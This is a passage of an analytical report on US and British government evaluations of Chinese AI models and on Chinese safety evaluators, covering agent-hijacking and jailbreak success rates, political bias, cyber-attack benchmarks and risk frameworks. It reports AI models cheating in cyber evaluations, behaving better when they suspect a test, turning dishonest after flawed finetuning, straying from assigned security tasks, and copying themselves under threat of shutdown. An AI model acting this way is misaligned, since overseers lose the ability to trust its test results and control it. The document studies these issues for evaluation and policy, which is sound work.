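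The gap is large, but the figure of 12 depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators choose. In the January 2025 work, the best standard attack hijacked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks specifically for that model, and these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. When an attack works 81% of the time on one model, no other model can be more than about 1.2 times as vulnerable to it. Repeating attacks also raised the success rate. On a set of five harmful tasks, the average rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the evaluators tried each attack 25 times.

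A later public contest supports the ranking, if not the exact ratio. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. So DeepSeek's models would probably still have done worse if CAISI had attacked the American ones harder, though by a smaller multiple.

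A Chinese co-evaluator had good reason to accept this finding. Success is easy to define, since the agent either sent the email or did not, and CAISI has published its additions to AgentDojo. The evaluator could fairly have asked for equal effort in attacking each model and separate results for each task, as CAISI itself advises. They could also have asked for a separate score for gpt-oss, because NIST's announcement gives only an average for the American models and readers cannot tell whether open-weight models in general are easier to hijack. At least one later Chinese model did much better. CAISI (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

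### Jailbreaking

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives slightly different figures for public jailbreak prompts, 95% to 100% against 5% to 12%. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that result in the general press.

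Few people dispute that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but explanations differ. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the weakness to pressure from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to build competitive models as fast as possible. Hartford attributes it to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. He adds that gpt-oss is also very easy to jailbreak, though he offers no measurements. The 8% figure does not refute him, because it is an average for the American models under one technique, and another technique might have worked better on gpt-oss.

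The 94% is harder to interpret for a model whose refusals any user can train away. A low jailbreak score would not stop someone who wants help with a crime, whether the model is R1-0528 or gpt-oss. Refusals and filters are a real barrier in GPT-5 or Opus 4, because users never get the weights and the developer can block new jailbreaks once it learns of them. The score matters to a company that builds a customer-service bot on DeepSeek, because the bot's users can attack it only through what they type, though the company can also add its own filters, as Hartford recommends.

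CAISI's comparison was therefore a fair warning to businesses but weak evidence about national security, which depends more on what the models can do without refusals. CAISI took a step towards measuring that in 2026, when it tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. A Chinese partner would not have that access, but both sides could remove the refusals from DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss and compare the modified models.

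### Political narratives

NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. A model's score is the share of the CCP talking points listed for each question that its answer agrees with, averaged over the questions.

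The absolute rates are lower than "four times" suggests. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was roughly twice theirs in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese. CAISI later enlarged the question set and warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

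Independent researchers have found a similar pattern but disagree about where it comes from. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of other models, most of them Western, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. That suggests the bias depends partly on who runs the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports evidence that the bias is in the weights. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek and Qwen models that they linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Because the weights are open, they were able to measure the pattern's effect by turning it up and down while the models answered 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

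This finding would have been the hardest for a Chinese co-evaluator to accept. American officials decided which statements were inaccurate, and a Chinese institute could not safely agree with them in public about Tiananmen. Hartford also points out that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. A joint team could have added questions about American bias, but it would still have had to agree on the right answers.

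Later work suggests a more promising test. FDD (2025), from another Washington think tank, describes research in which DeepSeek's top model normally wrote code about as secure as its closest Western competitors' code, but did much worse when the prompt contained phrases that the CCP considers sensitive. Evaluators can check whether code is secure without agreeing about Chinese history, though choosing the phrases would still be awkward for a Chinese institute.

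### The reception

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. "Far behind" fairly describes the cyber scores, but DeepSeek V3.1 scored 1.2 points below the best American model on MMLU-Pro. CAISI tested only one foreign developer, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general.

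The evaluators were more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk quotes their statement that including models in the study does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". They called the results preliminary and said their measurements had known limitations. A Chinese co-evaluator could have signed their text much more easily than Lutnick's.

Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios also quotes Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Most of that growth followed the release of R1, the model that made the company famous.

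Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. He mainly argues that it conflates using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running the weights on one's own hardware, which does not. He also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware. NIST had not claimed to find any, and CAISI ran the weights itself, so its security results apply to people who do the same. His argument is stronger against Lutnick's framing than against the tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports him on privacy but notes that risks in the weights and the surrounding software still need independent evaluation.

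Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have published a detailed reply. However, Huawei and Zhejiang University were already working on the weak safeguards. They produced a modified version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. CAISI did not include it in the study. A joint team could have given R1 and R1-Safe the same malicious requests to test Huawei's claim and measure how much of the weakness further training could fix.

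## US and British assessments of later Chinese models

Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published assessments of three more Chinese models and tested a fourth with UK AISI. The tone was calmer than in the 2025 assessment of DeepSeek, and CAISI gave the Chinese developers more credit. From May 2026, it also gave each model a single overall score, which it used to estimate how many months Chinese developers were behind.

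### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, on the eight public benchmarks it had already used for DeepSeek's models. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40% on the Cybench hacking exercises, and Kimi was barely ahead at fixing software bugs, 56.2% to 54.8%. The improvement was more than modest on CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also beat GPT-5 in one of the maths competitions, 93.1% to 91.8%.

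CAISI repeated its test of political narratives with more questions. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the listed CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. None of CAISI's 2026 assessments included this test, which was the part of the 2025 work that a Chinese co-evaluator would have found hardest to endorse.

The 2025 assessment had stressed how fast DeepSeek's models were spreading. This time, CAISI reported that few people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

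### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives scores in per cent, and includes GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in July.

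| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems in science | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
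| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |

### How the aggregate score works

The models are hard to rank from this table. V4 Pro scores higher than Opus 4.6 at maths but much lower at hacking, and an average of the nine percentages would depend on how hard each benchmark was. CAISI therefore used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as questions, and places both on one scale.

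Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI estimates both abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks, giving equal weight to each field and to each benchmark within a field. It can compare two models that did not take exactly the same tests if the tests overlap enough.

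CAISI reports the abilities in points, like chess ratings. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If one model solves 50% of tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, so it solves one in eleven, or about 9%.

The same 400 points make much less difference on easy tasks. If the stronger model solves 99% of them, its odds of success are 99 to 1. The weaker model's odds are then 9.9 to 1, so it solves about 91%. Every model in the table scores above 90% on the three maths benchmarks, so those benchmarks do little to separate the models.

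V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

No single benchmark in the table shows such a wide gap. The largest is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where scores of 71% and 32% correspond to odds about five times apart. The gaps are smaller partly because every benchmark includes tasks that both models solve or both fail, which dilute the difference. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field, but V4 Pro is much better at maths than at hacking, so its score depends on how CAISI weights the two.

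### From points to months

To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, defining a frontier model as one that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which was roughly eight months. V4 Pro's score also implies a lag of about eight months, because it is close to that of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

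Statistical error in V4 Pro's score has little effect on the estimate. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks could change the estimate much more.

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. It led on four of the other six benchmarks and was at most 5 points behind on the remaining two. If only these nine benchmarks counted, CAISI's weighting would give the first three half the total weight, but CAISI also used older benchmarks to fit the scale.

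Outsiders cannot check two of the three benchmarks, because PortBench is private to CAISI and CAISI used a version of ARC-AGI-2 whose tasks are not public. Hartford objected to the 2025 assessment on the grounds that nobody else can reproduce private results. That objection is stronger here because the headline finding depends partly on such results. A Chinese institute using only public tests would probably have found a much shorter lag. Public leaderboards can also show a small gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of the LiveBench leaderboard after the release of V4.1 Flash.

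In CAISI's favour, it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. CAISI's use of private tests can also be defended on the usual ground that developers can train on public questions.

Training on public questions can't be the whole explanation, though. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the exercises. V4 Pro is probably weaker at long practical tasks as well as less familiar with the private ones. Joint evaluators could therefore measure much of the gap in hacking without secret questions.

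### Whether V4 Pro is cheaper

CAISI also changed how it compared costs. It ruled out American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025 CAISI had reported that a small OpenAI model was cheaper than DeepSeek's.

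The rule is clearer than the choice of GPT-5-mini was in 2025, but the comparison is still narrow. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failures. It also left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The rule would exclude a model that costs more per token, even if it needs so few tokens that it is cheaper for the whole job.

The comparison used the developers' own prices. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but only about a fifth as much for input its servers had recently processed. Agents reread the same text at every step, so V4 Pro's cost advantage depends partly on how much of that text the host stores.

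### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment three weeks later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. That makes it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. A separate UK AISI study put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind in cyber.

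The results do not establish that China gained two months on the United States between May and July. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks used for both models, but apart from the hacking exercises the differences were about 2 points or less. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added a cyber benchmark, ExploitBench, which may account for some of the apparent progress.

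CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is also fairer to the developer than the 2025 work. It sets Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's findings and explains where they differ. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

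The hijacking test addresses one complaint about the 2025 assessment, that a single set of attacks may work better against some models than others. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, picked the ones that worked best against that model in a trial round, and used those in the real test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran software that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

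In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the biology was correct.

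CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused.

### Kimi K3: the joint British and American test

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, and updated the assessment in August. No Chinese body took part. The two institutes tested the model on ExploitBench and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones".

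ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

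The Last Ones is a network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside it and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
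| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The 76% figure comes from Shen, who notes that the American models in that average are unnamed. GLM-5.2 had scored only 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment earlier that month. The institutes did not explain the difference, but it is far too small to affect the comparison with the leading models.

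K3 was clearly behind, but it fully succeeded in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They added that a real network would usually be harder to attack, because The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

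Two other findings from UK AISI that July are reasons for some caution about the K3 assessment. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears, so K3 might have got further with more than 100 million tokens. It also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The K3 assessment contains no check for cheating by K3 or the American models, and a Chinese co-evaluator would have good reason to ask for one.

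### Safeguards off, and weights not yet out

The institutes tested the closed American models without their system-level safeguards, which are filters a developer runs around a model to block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the American models would have refused some tasks they could do, and their scores would have been too low. K3 attempted every task, so its own safeguards did not lower its scores.

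This was the right way to compare ability, but an ordinary user can't switch off the filters on an American model. For someone who wants help with an attack and has only public access, the practical gap between K3 and the American models is probably smaller than the gap in scores. For some tasks, K3 may even be more useful.

K3 was also not yet an open-weight model when the institutes published their results. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, four days later. The institutes did not say how they had accessed the model, but they attributed the small number of tests to its "hosting setup". As a result, K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

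With GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI had downloaded the weights instead of using Z.ai's own service. If the institutes tested K3 on Moonshot's servers, the company could have seen their tasks, and the hosted model might have differed from the one it later published. But early testing lets evaluators warn a developer while it can still withhold the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot did publish the weights, under its own licence. A Chinese institute could now run ExploitBench on the published model and compare its score with the 32%.

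### What the two institutes gained

The US and British institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange staff, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. That experience probably helped them publish within a week of K3's release.

Working together also let the two institutes combine their work. CAISI had its scoring method and recent ExploitBench results for other models, and UK AISI had spent months testing models on simulated networks. Together they could compare K3 with models they had already tested faster than one institute could have alone. A result from two governments is also harder to dismiss as American advocacy, though probably not in Beijing, since Britain is a close American ally.

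The British and American teams did not publish separate scores for K3. In the 2024 pilot with Llama, readers could see that three institutes had first obtained different results, and why. With K3 they see only one set of numbers, so they cannot tell whether the teams checked each other's work or divided it up. Evaluators in a joint test with China would need to publish both sides' scores, because few readers in either country would trust a single figure agreed in private.

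### Models released since July

Neither institute appears to have published a test of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. The official results therefore cover models that their developers have already replaced. Outside estimates of the lag still vary. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 and suggests it could grow to nine.

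GLM-5.3 is the more worrying omission. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. If Z.ai's test is comparable with the institutes', GLM-5.3 scores about halfway between Kimi K3 and the leading American models of July. Z.ai also said that its systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The company withheld the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with security partners it had vetted, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

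Z.ai says it achieved this without changing the underlying base model, by giving GLM-5.2 more training on practical tasks. If so, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 accurately in July, but its results could not have shown how much more the same base model would be able to do about a month later. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try something similar. Evaluators of open-weight models should therefore test what further training adds. Such testing is expensive, and CAISI did not attempt it with GLM-5.2.

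Kimi K3.1 Pro also came from further training of an earlier model, Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen reports particularly large gains in work that involves repeated coding, debugging and tool use, skills that are also useful in a cyberattack. Because the weights are public, evaluators in any country can check Moonshot's claim that it limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

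## What Chinese evaluators test and publish

A Chinese laboratory could check Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as UK AISI could. Several Chinese bodies already publish tests for dangerous abilities, some in English and some covering American models. But China lacks an evaluator that both publishes its test results and speaks for the government. The groups with the best published work have no authority to commit Beijing to anything, while government officials publish rules and warnings but hardly any measurements.

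In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. The gap is narrower in the United States, where CAISI is a government office with its own testers.

### The possible partners

The China AI Safety and Development Association does not appear to have published a test of any model, though it sounds like CAISI's natural counterpart. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It links existing institutions such as Tsinghua, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Beijing Academy of AI, and can represent them abroad. Its members would have to do the testing, and they answer to different ministries, universities and city governments.

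Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has the most complete published record. It can run large agent tests and also develops its own models. Its reports are research papers published under its scientists' names and do not state government policy. But because the laboratory is state-backed, it would be unlikely to join a test with American officials without higher-level approval.

CAICT is the industry ministry's own think tank, so it is closer than the other evaluators to a ministry with power over industry. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, warns that testing AI systems for safety is getting harder and offers companies a framework for action. A foreign government could treat an agreement with CAICT as semi-official, though the ministry would still make the final decision.

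The Beijing Academy of AI is a government-backed non-profit research institute that runs FlagEval, a public platform for comparing models. It was the Chinese partner in Singapore's 2024 red-teaming challenge. It could contribute good testers but no official commitment, and US export restrictions on it would complicate joint work.

University groups are freer to publish but have even less authority. They have good contacts abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on AI safety, lists both Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley on its steering committee. Many Chinese researchers also hold several posts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a set of frontier-risk tests, comes mostly from researchers who belong to both the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An American office that had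 to vet its partners would find such ties hard to sort out.

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It has no official standing, but it works with almost everyone and was China's partner in Singapore's 2026 challenge. Its independence from developers is less clear. A team from Concordia and Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for releasing powerful open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM models would be obvious candidates for a joint test, so Concordia would be better placed to organise such a test than to grade it.

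### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

The laboratory and Concordia wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework together, and the laboratory applies it to real models in its technical reports. The framework's thresholds are red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that developers should strengthen their safeguards.

The first report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the lower, yellow line for self-replication or deception, but no model did for cyberattacks or AI research.

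Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the work in February 2026 as version 1.5. They ran new tests in five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry, and collusion. They chose 13 models:

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| American | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |
| Chinese | Kimi K2 Instruct, GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1, Qwen3-235B Thinking, Seed-OSS-36B, Hunyuan-A13B | Qwen3-Max, Doubao Seed 1.8 |

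Chinese evaluators already test the leading American closed models without any agreement between governments. They presumably do so as ordinary customers, with the developers' filters switched on, so a Chinese score for GPT-5.2 on a hacking task may be too low. CAISI has tested such models with the filters off.

Liu and colleagues write that their selection includes DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models, but none of these is among the 13 on the list. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier edition. The laboratory's newest report therefore contains no result for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that CAISI has studied most.

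The laboratory used two kinds of test for cyberattacks. One was Cybench, which CAISI and the Network have also used. The evaluators ran each agent on an isolated machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. They treated the results as a measure of uplift, meaning how much a model would help a human attacker. Models that were better at general reasoning also did better here. They solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Agents usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at debugging their own mistakes.

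The other test, PACEbench, requires the model to carry out an attack without human help, from analysing a weakness to producing a working exploit. Version 1.5 added 17 environments, bringing the total to 32.

The laboratory finished testing on 31 January 2026, and its findings were soon out of date. By July, Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack once, and the two best American models had completed it in most of their attempts. That test differs from the laboratory's, but it also requires long planning.

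The laboratory's work on behaviour is less familiar from CAISI's reports:

- In the deception tests, further training on data of which only 1% to 5% was flawed made models dishonest about unrelated subjects.
- In the persuasion tests, models tried to change the opinions of other models. Newer reasoning models were better at it than older ones. A training method designed by the laboratory reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62%, with no loss of general ability.
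- For AI research, the evaluators studied agents that collect memories and tools as they work. The agents picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them to be careful gave only superficial protection.
- In the self-replication tests, a model has to set up a working copy of itself on another machine. A new version adds the repeated threat of being shut down.

The deception experiment suits joint work particularly well because a Western team could download GLM-4.7 or Gemma 3, train it on the same flawed data and see whether it became dishonest in the same way.

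### Concordia's platform and other published tests

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia argues that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that one-off outside tests cannot show trends. It tracks whether the risks are growing, whereas CAISI tracks how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones.

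In July, 机器之心's *AI失控能否被提前观测* (2026) reported on a Tsinghua team's work on predicting loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), probably the full account of that work, breaks self-replication into smaller tasks: finding the agent's files, obtaining the weights, copying files to another machine, and starting the copy there. It measures how often a model completes each task and combines the rates into an estimate for the whole sequence, so no model has to copy itself from start to finish.

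The same paper tests cyber ability on three levels: multiple-choice questions, hacking exercises, and writing a working exploit. Its questions on hazardous science come partly from public benchmarks and partly from international guidance on handling nuclear material. Such questions are safer to share with a foreign partner than a government's own questions, but some of them may be in a model's training data.

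Commercial and private laboratories have also begun to publish. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which calls itself "Eastern-rooted" and aims to do transparent third-party testing. AI systems in its simulated networks exploited real weaknesses in websites, moved through company-style internal networks, and altered their attack code to get past defences. AgentCyberRange is the closest published Chinese equivalent to the network that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3, and it is open, so both could run it themselves.

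A Chinese security firm, 方寸跃迁 (Fangcun Yueqian), tested an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reports that the model had improved on several measures of safety, but that models often suspected they were being tested. They voiced this suspicion in 77% to 95% of cases where the task obviously conflicted with safety, and in 25% to 67% of cases where the evaluators disguised the task as ordinary engineering or research. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use, so the disguised version is the better test, though far from perfect.

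### Whether Chinese and Western results agree

The public results give very little evidence of whether Chinese and Western evaluators would get the same score for the same model, because the two sides have seldom tested the same version in the same way. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Kimi K2 Instruct and GLM-4.7, while CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2. GPT-5.2 appears in both sides' work, but CAISI used it as a reference point on its own combined scale, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has no equivalent scale.

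Two firms tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in different ways. The Israeli firm A Security gave it a security task and found it strong at discovering flaws but more likely than its rivals to stray from its assignment. Fangcun Yueqian ran other kinds of safety tests and found that the model was safer than before. Both findings can be right, because a model can improve on some safety tests and still stray more than its competitors on a security task.

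Chinese and Western evaluators agree on some broader points. CAISI's results fit the Shanghai finding that more capable models are generally better at hacking, although the link is loose, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is much better at maths than at hacking. Western evaluators also find that models suspect they are being tested. According to 新智元, Apollo Research, a London evaluation group, recorded such suspicion in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the previous model.

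None of this is replication. Even the three friendly institutes that tested Llama in 2024 got different maths scores until they compared their code. A Chinese and an American team that have never compared code should expect a gap at least as large.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The government's list of AI risks has moved closer to the evaluators' lists. On 14 September 2026, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. This framework is separate from the risk management framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft version 3.0 alongside two official bodies. The Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the previous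 version and saw the drafting as a way for the party-state to understand a technology before deciding what to do about it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise from using it, and secondary effects on society. The preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework also names models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training as well as afterwards.

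Some of these worries had reached senior circles earlier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned about self-improving AI.

Framework 3.0 is non-binding guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules, and the third may also do so.

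The binding rules are mainly in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. These apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, and they let regulators inspect its training data and algorithms. Zhao points out that merely publishing weights may not count as offering a service. Chinese regulators may therefore have the least legal authority over open-weight models, the ones a joint test would cover.

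Officials also admit that testing has gaps. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre says China still needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. A second official describes the plan as self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and re-checks by regulators. The plan would give outside evaluators a recognised role, but not the right to enter a laboratory while a model is in training.

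### Shared hazards and separate ones

The published tests overlap in some areas and hardly at all in others.

| Hazard | Published Chinese tests | CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models |
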